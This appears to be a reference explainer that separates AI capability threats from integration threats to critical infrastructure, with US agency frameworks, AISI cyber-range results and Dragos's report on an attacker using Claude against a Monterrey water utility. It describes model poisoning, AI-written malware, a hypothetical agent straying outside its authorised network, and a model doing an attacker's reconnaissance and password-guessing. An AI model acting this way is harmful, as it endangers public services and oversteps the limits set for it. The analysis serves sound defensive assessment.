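# Threats from more capable AI and threats from AI inside critical infrastructure: how security assessments separate them

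## Critical infrastructure, risk and the bodies that assess it

Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, and part of their work on it concerns the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, transport and communications. AI can endanger these systems in quite different ways. An attacker who wants to stop the pumps at a town's waterworks, but cannot program the small industrial computer that controls them, might use an AI model to write working code, even if the waterworks itself uses no AI. AI used within infrastructure can also cause harm without any attack. For example, a grid operator, which keeps electricity supply and demand in balance, might use an AI tool to forecast the next day's demand. If a cold spell is unlike anything in the tool's training data, the forecast could be far too low, leaving the operator with too few power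 stations ready by evening.

Either event could leave people without a basic service, but the grid operator, unlike the waterworks, could have avoided its trouble by not buying AI. A 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same distinction between risk from the malicious use of AI against infrastructure and risk from weaknesses and failures in the AI that operators have installed.

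The AI in the two examples also differs. In October 2023, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess AI risks to infrastructure. His order defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, gives this definition. The definition easily includes a demand forecaster, as well as the tools that infrastructure companies have used for years to spot odd traffic on their networks.

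A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a letter or write software, including software for an attacker, and it may no longer be among the most capable a year later.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. To get into a network, an agent can run a scan, write code to exploit a weakness, read the error message when the code fails, and try again. Operators can also use agents in their own businesses, which CSET lists among the newer uses of AI available to them.

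### What counts as critical infrastructure

Shortly after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure in US law as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would do debilitating harm to security, the national economy, public health or safety, or a combination of these. The definition depends on how severe the loss would be and does not specify a cause, so the loss could come from a hacker, a flood or a faulty forecast.

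The test has proved hard to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the government's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and damage to national security. By May 2021 its priority list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier.

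A list of assets can also miss dependencies. The supply of electricity may depend on a demand-forecasting program, yet nobody would list that program alongside dams and nuclear plants. Partly to account for such dependencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates infrastructure protection, drew up a separate list of 55 "national critical functions". These are services that the country must keep running, whichever assets provide them.

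The government organizes its day-to-day work by sector. Presidential directives set out 16 sectors, each with one or more lead agencies called sector risk management agencies (SRMAs).

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
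| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

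The waterworks and the grid operator therefore answer to different lead agencies, although the pumps need electricity to run.

### Office computing and operational technology

A utility's office computers handle email, payroll and billing. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes. At a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a storage tank, and a controller compares the reading with the level engineers have set and switches the pump on or off. This loop repeats all day, mostly without anyone watching.

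When an office system goes wrong, the immediate damage is to information. A bill may be incorrect, or customers' records may leak. This can be expensive, but staff can often restore the files from a backup. Operational technology (OT) produces movement, heat, pressure or current. If a controller receives a false reading or an altered instruction, a pump may keep running after the tank is full or stand idle while the tank drains, and reinstalling the software will not refill the tank or repair a burnt-out motor.

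Physical faults can also spread far from where they start. The Congressional Research Service recounts a fire in January 2019 at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats so that the gas network would not collapse, and carmakers halted production. The utility's own investigation found that staff had maintained the equipment properly and that a routine release of gas had become dangerous in high winds. The episode shows why the computers that control such stations matter, even though neither an attacker nor a computer caused the fire.

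Office systems and OT used to be easier to keep apart. Network connections let operators monitor and run equipment remotely, but CSET notes that they also gave attackers new ways in. In May 2026 CISA began urging operators to plan for emergencies in which they would disconnect OT from business systems, outside suppliers and telecommunications networks, and keep essential services running while isolated (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

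The link between office systems and physical equipment matters for AI whether or not anyone is attacking. An intruder who gets in through an office email account may be able to reach a pump. A forecasting tool may be installed on an office computer and control no equipment directly, while its forecasts determine how many power stations run. Where software is installed is therefore a poor guide to whether its errors will have physical effects.

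### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

Official assessments distinguish between "threat" and "risk", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably, and much of the argument over AI and infrastructure depends on the difference. Suppose, in the waterworks example, that no AI is involved anywhere and that anyone on the internet can log in to the pump controller with its factory password.

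The threat is who or what could cause harm, here a criminal who would stop the pumps and demand a ransom. The vulnerability is the weakness that would allow the harm, here the factory password. The consequence is the resulting damage, such as 40,000 people without tap water for two days. Likelihood is the chance that this happens within some period. An assessor combines likelihood with the size of the consequence to determine the level of risk, and GAO insists that both are needed.

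The simplest way to combine likelihood and cost is to multiply them. If *p* is the chance of the event in a year and *c* is its cost, the expected yearly loss is *p* × *c*. Suppose the pump attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the town $5 million. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year, far more than the town would pay someone to change the password. If the billing system fails every other year and each failure costs $20,000, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. The town should therefore secure the pump first, even though the billing system fails far more often. It could not make this comparison without an estimate of likelihood.

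Multiplying likelihood by cost can give very different risks the same score. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of a $1 billion disaster also works out at $100,000 a year, but few people would want a town to treat that disaster and the pump attack as equals. Agencies often use rankings instead of money, and the template that CISA issued in August 2024 for AI risk assessments allowed percentages or rankings. Likelihood is usually harder to estimate than impact. CISA officials told GAO that infrastructure sectors had little historical data on AI to work from.

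GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat is *capable* of exploiting a vulnerability, but it defines the level of risk using the probability that the event happens. The two probabilities differ because a criminal who could stop a town's pumps may never try. The difference matters for AI because a model that writes controller code would make the criminal more capable, while the password would be as weak as before and the damage to the town just as great. How much this raises the likelihood of an attack depends on how many people wanted to stop the pumps and lacked only the skill.

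GAO's vocabulary fits accidents less well than attacks because it is the language of computer security. GAO defines a vulnerability as something a threat source can "exploit", and describes impact largely in terms of *unauthorized* disclosure, alteration or destruction of information. Accidents can still fit, since GAO counts any circumstance or event that could do harm as a threat. A freak cold spell therefore qualifies, and a forecasting tool trained only on mild winters can count as a vulnerability. But an assessor who follows the definitions closely will find the attack on the waterworks easier to describe than the failure at the grid operator.

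### Who judges what in the United States

The intelligence community, the agencies that gather and analyse secret information for the US government, judges threats to the country, as does DHS, which focuses on threats at home. They usually produce threat assessments, official judgements of which actors and developments endanger the country, typically over the coming year. Analysts can judge that a foreign state wants to disable American water systems, and has the skill to do it, without knowing the password to any waterworks. Because that judgement doesn't depend on how well the waterworks are protected, a threat assessment alone cannot give a level of risk.

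That takes knowledge of the sector, which the SRMAs are responsible for providing. Nine federal departments and agencies serve as SRMAs. Risk assessment became part of their statutory duties only in 2021, and some officials told GAO that they were developing the capability to analyze risk in response. The agencies depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. SRMA officials have complained to GAO that voluntary cooperation and a shortage of dedicated staff and money make it hard to know what is happening in their sectors.

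CISA, which Congress created in 2018, coordinates the rest. One of its offices looks for the most significant risks across all 16 sectors, and another connects it with the intelligence agencies, so CISA is supposed to combine judgements about threats with judgements about sectors. It also acts for DHS as lead or joint lead in ten sectors, so it is the largest participant in the process it coordinates.

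These arrangements have been changing since early 2025. In March 2025, DHS abolished the framework under which companies and agencies could discuss weaknesses in confidence, and told federal bodies to pass most infrastructure risk management to the states. Press reports that spring suggested that up to a third of CISA's workforce could eventually leave. DHS also told GAO that it had paused work on the 2024 presidential memorandum that set out the current division of roles, pending a review. Officials did not expect the review's final guidance before June 2026.

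Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that CISA set up a new system of councils for government and industry in July 2026. In October, the agency published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its own capabilities as it "rebuilds after staffing cuts" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

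One choice in that strategy affects the two opening examples. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, CISA intends to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", which means planning for any cause of failure, from a storm to a hacker. It will concentrate on finding and removing adversaries and on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most harm. All-hazards planning is meant to cover cases like a forecasting tool that fails without an adversary. Such a failure could still get CISA's attention because of its severe consequences, but only if someone has worked those out beforehand.

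Private companies own much of the infrastructure and make most of the decisions that determine how vulnerable it is. In the United States, the owner has final responsibility for assessing and reducing risk to its assets. Federal agencies mostly advise, share information and offer free services, but they sometimes impose requirements. The Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary standards for pipelines until 2021, when a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency then issued binding orders.

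A problem with voluntary arrangements is that companies do not bear all the losses from a failure. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study which found that a company's own calculation of costs and benefits was the main factor in how much it invested in reducing risk. In the Michigan fire, the gas utility paid for its wrecked equipment and lost business, but other firms had to stop work and households had to put up with the cold. A company that counts only its own losses will estimate smaller consequences than a government would, and therefore a lower risk, from the same facts.

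The government often lacks those facts as well. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make many infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents, which would at least give assessors incident counts for estimating likelihood. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 DHS was still arranging meetings to hear comments on it.

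## What separates the two kinds of threat

A capability threat exists or grows because AI systems can do more, whether or not infrastructure operators use AI. For example, a criminal might use an AI model to write code that stops a waterworks' pumps. An integration threat exists or grows because operators have built AI into the running of infrastructure, as when a grid operator's AI tool misjudges demand in a cold spell.

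Neither name is an official term. The distinction between them is a stricter version of the one Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) drew in the CSET workshop report *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*.

Both definitions include "grows" because AI seldom creates an entirely new danger. Crichton and colleagues point out that capable, motivated attackers were already targeting infrastructure, so adding AI does not necessarily produce a new threat. Participants at their workshop were mostly concerned that AI might enable attacks that are not yet possible or make future attacks more severe.

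An AI system can "do more" than earlier systems if it completes tasks they could not, or completes the same tasks more reliably or with less help from a skilled user. Needing less skilled help matters most at the waterworks, because a lack of skill was what limited the criminal there.

"The running of infrastructure" covers more than direct control of equipment. It includes the demand forecaster, because the operator acts on its output, but not a chatbot that helps the same company write leaflets, unless the chatbot gives an intruder a way into more important systems.

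Calling both kinds "threats" is a little loose. In risk assessment terms, more capable AI mostly strengthens the threat, since it helps whoever or whatever could do harm, while installing AI in critical infrastructure mostly adds vulnerabilities. An "integration threat" is therefore often a new weakness together with anything that might cause harm through it, such as a hacker or a cold spell.

### Two tests

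Two thought experiments make the definitions easier to apply. They are this reference's own device and do not come from any official document.

The removal test is a thought experiment in which operators take all AI out of their systems overnight, while everyone else keeps theirs. If the threat remains, the operators' AI cannot be what sustains it. In the freeze test, AI never becomes more capable than it is today, but operators keep installing it. If the new installations make the threat grow, it is at least partly an integration threat. Both tests apply only to dangers in which AI plays some part. Flooding would also remain a threat after operators removed their AI, but that doesn't make it a capability threat.

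A criminal who uses an AI model to write malware (harmful software) for a pump controller at a waterworks that has no AI poses a capability threat. The removal test changes nothing, because the waterworks has no AI to remove. Under the freeze test, the criminal keeps the model he already has, and AI that operators install elsewhere does not help him. Attacks like this could still become more common if more criminals learn to use existing models, but the installations would not be the reason.

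Suppose an attacker poisons a load-forecasting model, which predicts electricity demand from past records of weather and demand. If the attacker can get at those records and lower the demand figures for cold evenings, the model will learn to underestimate demand on such evenings. Without the model, the attacker would need a different attack to cause a blackout. Under the freeze test the threat grows, because every operator that installs such a model gives attackers another target. Poisoning is therefore an integration threat even though it involves an attacker, and it would be one even if the attacker used no AI.

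When a forecasting model fails in unprecedented weather, the integration threat is only the harm beyond what would have occurred if the operator's engineers had used older methods. Nobody forecasts well in conditions that have never occurred. If the engineers would have been just as wrong, the AI added no danger and removing it would gain nothing. The AI could have added harm if, for example, it was less accurate than the engineers would have been, or if they had stopped checking its forecasts.

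The freeze test gives a clearer answer here, because the danger spreads as more operators depend on such models. That dependence still had plenty of room to grow in early 2024. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the lead agencies reported relatively low use of AI for forecasting in their sectors, and most of their assessments found that AI adoption in general was rising. Progress in AI could even reduce this threat if newer models handled unusual weather better.

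An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a capability threat. An outbreak would burden hospitals, but the threat does not depend on how much AI is installed in waterworks, power stations or other infrastructure. DHS also handled the subject separately. WaterISAC's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure* (2024) records that the department released its AI guidelines for infrastructure alongside a report on the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

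The last example shows that the two kinds differ in scope. Integration threats always involve infrastructure, while AI attacks on infrastructure are only one part of the capability threats a country faces.

### CISA's three categories

American officials mostly divide these threats into three categories. CISA drew up the categories in December 2023 for the sector risk assessments that President Biden's order required, and DHS used them again in its April 2024 guidelines for operators.

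"Attacks using AI" means using AI "to automate, enhance, plan, or scale physical or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", in the 2023 wording that GAO reproduces. CISA's example is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into revealing sensitive information or weakening security. *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives further examples from the 2024 guidelines, including malware that operates on its own and physical attacks with autonomous machines.

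"Attacks targeting AI systems" are attacks on AI systems that support critical infrastructure, such as manipulating them into acting harmfully. Poisoning is one example. Another is evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that the system will misread, such as network traffic that a detection tool passes as harmless. Hogan Lovells also lists attacks that interrupt an AI service, model inversion (working backwards from a model to its training data) and model extraction (copying the model).

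"Failures in AI design and implementation" are faults in how people plan, build or run an AI system that make it break down or behave in unintended ways that harm infrastructure. The guidelines' examples include poor maintenance, statistical bias, relying on AI too much or too little, and brittleness. A brittle system, like the forecaster in the cold spell, works well in familiar conditions but breaks down outside them.

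Attacks using AI are mostly capability threats, and CISA's other two categories are mostly integration threats. This match is useful, but it has several exceptions.

CISA's definition of design failures does not specify whose AI has failed. For example, a software company might set an AI agent to test the security of its own network. Because of a design fault, the agent strays outside that network, gets into the controls of a waterworks that uses no AI, and stops a pump. This fits CISA's category because a malfunction has harmed infrastructure. But it is a capability threat, because the waterworks has no AI to remove and a less capable agent could not have got in. The 2024 wording, which appears in SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, refers to unintended consequences that "affect critical infrastructure operations", so the AI itself could be outside the infrastructure.

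Relying on AI too little is also an odd case. If a tool correctly warns of a failing transformer and the staff ignore it, the guidelines treat this as a failure of implementation. Yet unless the tool had replaced some other alarm, the company would have had no warning without it either, so removing the tool would not remove the danger.

The categories can also overlap. An attacker might use AI to find the best way to poison an operator's forecasting model, which would be both an attack using AI and an attack targeting AI. Hogan Lovells lists AI-enabled attacks on supply chains under attacks using AI, and weaknesses in supply chains under failures. An assessor who counted one compromised supplier under both headings would overstate the total.

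### Why the two kinds overlap and leave gaps

Dividing threats into these two categories has a logical flaw that better wording would not fix. The definition of a capability threat depends on the source of the danger, which is AI's growing abilities, while the definition of an integration threat depends on where someone has put the AI. A threat can therefore fit both categories or neither. Similarly, if a library sorted its collection into French books and books kept upstairs, a French book upstairs would fit both categories and an English book on the ground floor would fit neither.

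| | AI in operators' systems adds to the danger | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Greater AI capability adds to the danger** | An attacker's AI agent finds a weakness in an operator's AI tool | AI-written malware hits a controller with no AI nearby |
| **It does not** | A forecasting model fails in unprecedented weather | An AI coding tool leaves an error in ordinary controller software |

The bottom right-hand case is the least obvious. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers use an AI coding tool to help write conventional software for a pump controller. The tool makes a mistake that nobody notices, and the manufacturer sells the controller to a waterworks. The waterworks has no AI in its systems, but the trouble comes from the AI tool's mistake.

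It seems better to accept the gap than to call the error a capability threat on the grounds that the engineers used the tool only because AI had become good enough at programming. Operators also install AI because it has become good enough to be useful, so the same reasoning would make nearly every integration threat a capability threat too, and the distinction would disappear.

The coding error also shows a limit of the removal test. The danger remains when the operators' AI is removed, but this shows only that their AI is not the cause. To determine whether growing capability is the cause, an assessor has to consider what would happen if AI could do less.

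Other classifications also mix their principles. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists "misuse and criminal risks" alongside "critical system risks". As evidence for the latter, it cites a growing number of high-risk deployments, with rising risks of failure, misjudgment and overreliance. Misuse depends on someone's intent, while "critical system" describes where the harm happens, so a criminal who manipulated a hospital's AI would fit both categories.

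It is therefore safer to ask two separate questions about each threat than to sort it into one of two categories. An assessor can ask how much the threat depends on what AI can now do, and then how much it depends on the AI that infrastructure operators have installed.

### Three similar distinctions

People often confuse the split between capability and integration with three others. The table applies all four to the same examples. Its column on AI safety and AI security follows the definitions that Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

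| Example | Capability or integration | Misuse or accident | AI safety or AI security | Threat from AI or to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written malware, no AI at the target | Capability | Misuse | Unclear | From AI |
| Poisoned load-forecasting model | Integration | Misuse | Security | To AI, then from it |
| Forecasting model fails in unprecedented weather | Integration | Accident | Safety | From AI |
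| AI help with a biological weapon | Capability | Misuse | Unclear | From AI |

Misuse involves someone who means to do harm, and an accident does not. Misuse here includes attacks on AI. This distinction is separate from the one between capability and integration, even though the best-known capability threats involve misuse and the best-known integration threats are accidents. The poisoned forecaster, for example, is an integration threat with a deliberate attacker.

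Some capability threats also have no human attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, but it puts loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system, under malfunctions. Loss of control is still a capability threat, because a system would have to be very capable before losing control of it could endanger a country. Anyone who looked for capability threats only among criminals and foreign states would miss it. The report lists effects on the labour market and on human autonomy under systemic risks, and these are hard to describe as either misuse or accident.

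*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, separates attacks from accidents because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A threat modeller works out what an intelligent opponent would try, while a quality tester checks whether the system does its job when nobody is interfering. The taxonomy puts attacks on AI and harmful uses of AI into one category and unintentional failures into another. In CISA's terms, the first category combines attacks using AI with attacks targeting AI, which the split between capability and integration would separate.

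Lin and colleagues define AI safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They explain the difference with an ordinary message, such as a water level reading that a sensor in a tank sends to a controller.

To guard against accidental errors, the sensor sends each message *m* with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number calculated from the message by a public formula. The controller repeats the calculation on the message it receives. If noise on the line has changed a reading of 3 metres to 8, the result will almost certainly differ from the checksum, and the controller can reject the reading. But an attacker who alters the reading can use the same formula to calculate a matching checksum. To stop her, the sensor must instead attach a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*,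 *k*), which also depends on a secret key *k* that only the sensor and the controller hold. She cannot produce a matching code without the key.

A forecasting model likewise needs testing against unusual weather, which is a safety measure, and protection against poisoning, which is a security measure. Both measures address integration threats, so the distinction between safety and security divides those threats into two groups but does little to separate them from capability threats.

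The distinction between AI safety and AI security doesn't fit AI-written malware well. The harm is intended, which rules out AI safety, but the target is an ordinary pump controller, and the criminal may not have attacked any AI system. Lin and colleagues do count it as a security matter when an attacker manipulates a model into bypassing its safety filters and writing malicious code. Their definitions give no clear answer if the criminal used a model without filters, even though the malware would stop the pumps in both cases.

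Sources also differ in what they mean by "safety". Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use as part of AI safety. CISA and its American and foreign partners reserve the word for physical safety in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). A plant engineer may therefore call a system safe because it cannot burst a pipe, while an AI researcher may use the word much more broadly, to cover risks such as malicious use.

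The confusion causes practical problems. Crichton and colleagues found that operators often could not tell whether a problem with an AI system belonged under the AI risk framework or the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They give the example of bias in AI tools that help decide credit scores, which has both safety and security aspects. Companies also have established channels for reporting cyber incidents, but it is unclear whether and how they should share information about an AI failure that involves no attack, such as the grid operator's bad forecast.

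One distinction is between threats from AI and threats to AI. DHS said its 2024 guidelines dealt with threats "both to and from, and involving AI systems" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024). CISA likewise describes its AI roadmap as a plan to protect AI systems from cyber threats, deter the malicious use of AI against infrastructure, and promote beneficial uses of AI.

The distinction between threats to AI and threats from AI is close to the split between integration and capability, but the two don't always match. When an AI forecaster fails in cold weather, the threat comes from the AI, yet it is an integration threat because it exists only where an operator has installed the AI. If thieves copy a frontier model from its developer, the theft is a threat to AI, even if no infrastructure operator has ever used the model. If the thieves then use their copy to attack a waterworks, that attack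 is a capability threat.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI and security in critical infrastructure, gives another reason not to rely on the direction of attack. It accepts that attacks using AI and attacks on AI both matter, but argues that this distinction does not capture how frontier AI changes the underlying risk. On its account, infrastructure can fail because several things interact, such as a new AI capability, a way into the system, a breakdown of controls and an institution too weak to respond, and the direction of the attack describes only one part of that sequence.

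## Threats from more capable AI

An operator can refuse to install AI but cannot control what attackers use. A waterworks that still has the factory password on its pump controller can therefore face more risk as attackers' AI improves, even if nothing at the waterworks changes.

### How the danger reaches an operator with no AI

Many criminals can break into an office network, but few know how a pump controller works or what to do with one. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this lack of knowledge as the remaining barrier, and a capable model can supply some of what is missing. The industrial security company Dragos points out in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that ordinary network intruders far outnumber those who specialise in operational technology (OT). AI could therefore greatly increase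 the number of criminals able to threaten a plant, even if the total number of criminals stayed the same.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed a related change among 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that "orchestration", roughly how well users organised the AI's work into a whole operation, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer did. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught misusing its own models, so they may not be typical attackers.

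More capable AI also lets one attacker try more targets. If a utility faces *n* independent attempts a year, each with a chance *q* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 1%, two attempts a year give a chance of about 2%, and 50 give about 39%. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because one fix, such as a new password, might defeat all 50. But small waterworks that were never worth a skilled intruder's time have the most to lose if an attempt takes almost no effort.

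Even a failed attack may interrupt a service because, according to Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026), industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected data or commands.

The remaining effect is that AI can shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after a fix is published. When a manufacturer publishes a fix for a flaw in a controller, attackers can study the announcement and write code to use against machines that don't have the fix yet. Suppose a waterworks needs 30 days to test and install the fix, because a botched update could stop the pumps, and attackers used to need 40 days to write working code. The waterworks would have installed the fix ten days before the code was ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the waterworks is exposed for 28 days.

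In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. This is easier to do with office laptops than with industrial equipment such as pumps.

AI can make all of this possible without inventing anything. A criminal who learns from a model how to stop a pump is using knowledge that is new to him but that engineers have had for decades. An attack is new in a stronger sense if it uses a weakness or method that nobody has used before. Changing the factory password stops the old attack, no matter how fast it comes or who sends it. An unknown method may have no fix, in which case the operator has to notice the intruder, limit how far he can get and, if necessary, run the pumps by hand.

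So far, most of the evidence that AI can do new things comes from laboratories. Reports from real networks mostly describe old attacks that happen faster and more often.

### Tests on simulated networks

The most reliable evidence on what models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI has three advantages that investigators of real break-ins seldom have. It knows what help each model had, it repeats the attack several times, and it can compare models under the same conditions.

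One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

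Completing 22 steps overstates how close a model is to success. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that an earlier model's best run, which also reached 22 steps, covered only about 6 of the 14 hours of work then thought necessary for an expert. The paper also reports that letting a model process ten times as much text during an attack improved its results by up to 59%. This required no special expertise from the person running the model, so an attacker can partly make up for a lack of skill by spending more.

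A month after the first success, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the test networks as small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. No security staff or defensive software opposed it, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. These may include many utilities, since Infobae notes that infrastructure operators are often short of staff and money.

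AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called "Zero Energy", which simulates the office network of a fictional research company. It has stronger protections and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

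| Simulated network | Model and date of report (2026) | Complete attacks | Main defences absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, corporate) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Security staff, defensive software, penalties for setting off alarms |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | As above |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | As above |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps, industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None | As above |
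| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | As above |
| Zero Energy (no planted route, corporate) | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None | Security staff, any response to the intrusion |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | Every completed run | As above |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 | As above |

Zero Energy is also the best evidence that AI can do more than repeat known attacks. Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

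However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several weaknesses in the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for an intruder or responding to one. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

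The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance. But their chances against a real company could be lower than in the test, because somebody might notice the attack and stop it. NCSC likewise said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

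Only one of these three ranges, "Cooling Tower", covers industrial control systems. It simulates a seven-step attack, of which the best models up to February 2026 completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. Mythos Preview also failed in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking OT. The newer version's three successes in May were the first, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) notes. They show that a model can complete such an attack in a simulation without defenders. However, AISI has much more evidence for office networks than these three runs by one model, and real plants differ a great deal from one another.

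AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the longest task a model can complete four times out of five. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The estimates for long tasks are shaky because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

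The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in its June 2026 testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, that the latest models were in line with long-term trends and not a sudden jump. But its example was a test of software engineering, so it doesn't contradict AISI's measurements of cyber tasks. It makes little difference to the waterworks whether attackers' tools improved at the expected rate or faster.

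Who can get the tools matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor and ban their customers, but nobody can do this to users of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might not match the closed models' more recent jumps as quickly. If they do, it will be less reassuring that AISI tested models without safeguards, because some attackers will have equally capable models without them.

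Price may also stop being much of an obstacle to attackers. In AISI's comparison, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on the range, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed runs.

### What investigators have found in real networks

The most detailed account of an AI-assisted attempt on a utility concerns a case in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations and a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine those concerning the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the primary report on those materials, draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written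 malicious scripts.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial side and marked it as an important target, although the attacker had shown no interest in operational technology and little knowledge of it. Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the operational controls.

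Dragos saw no new techniques in the attack. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the attacker, but built it from methods that were already public. AI sped up the work, producing in hours tools that would normally take days or weeks. It also recognised the industrial server within hours of the break-in. Dragos said that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own in any real investigation, and that current models offered no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

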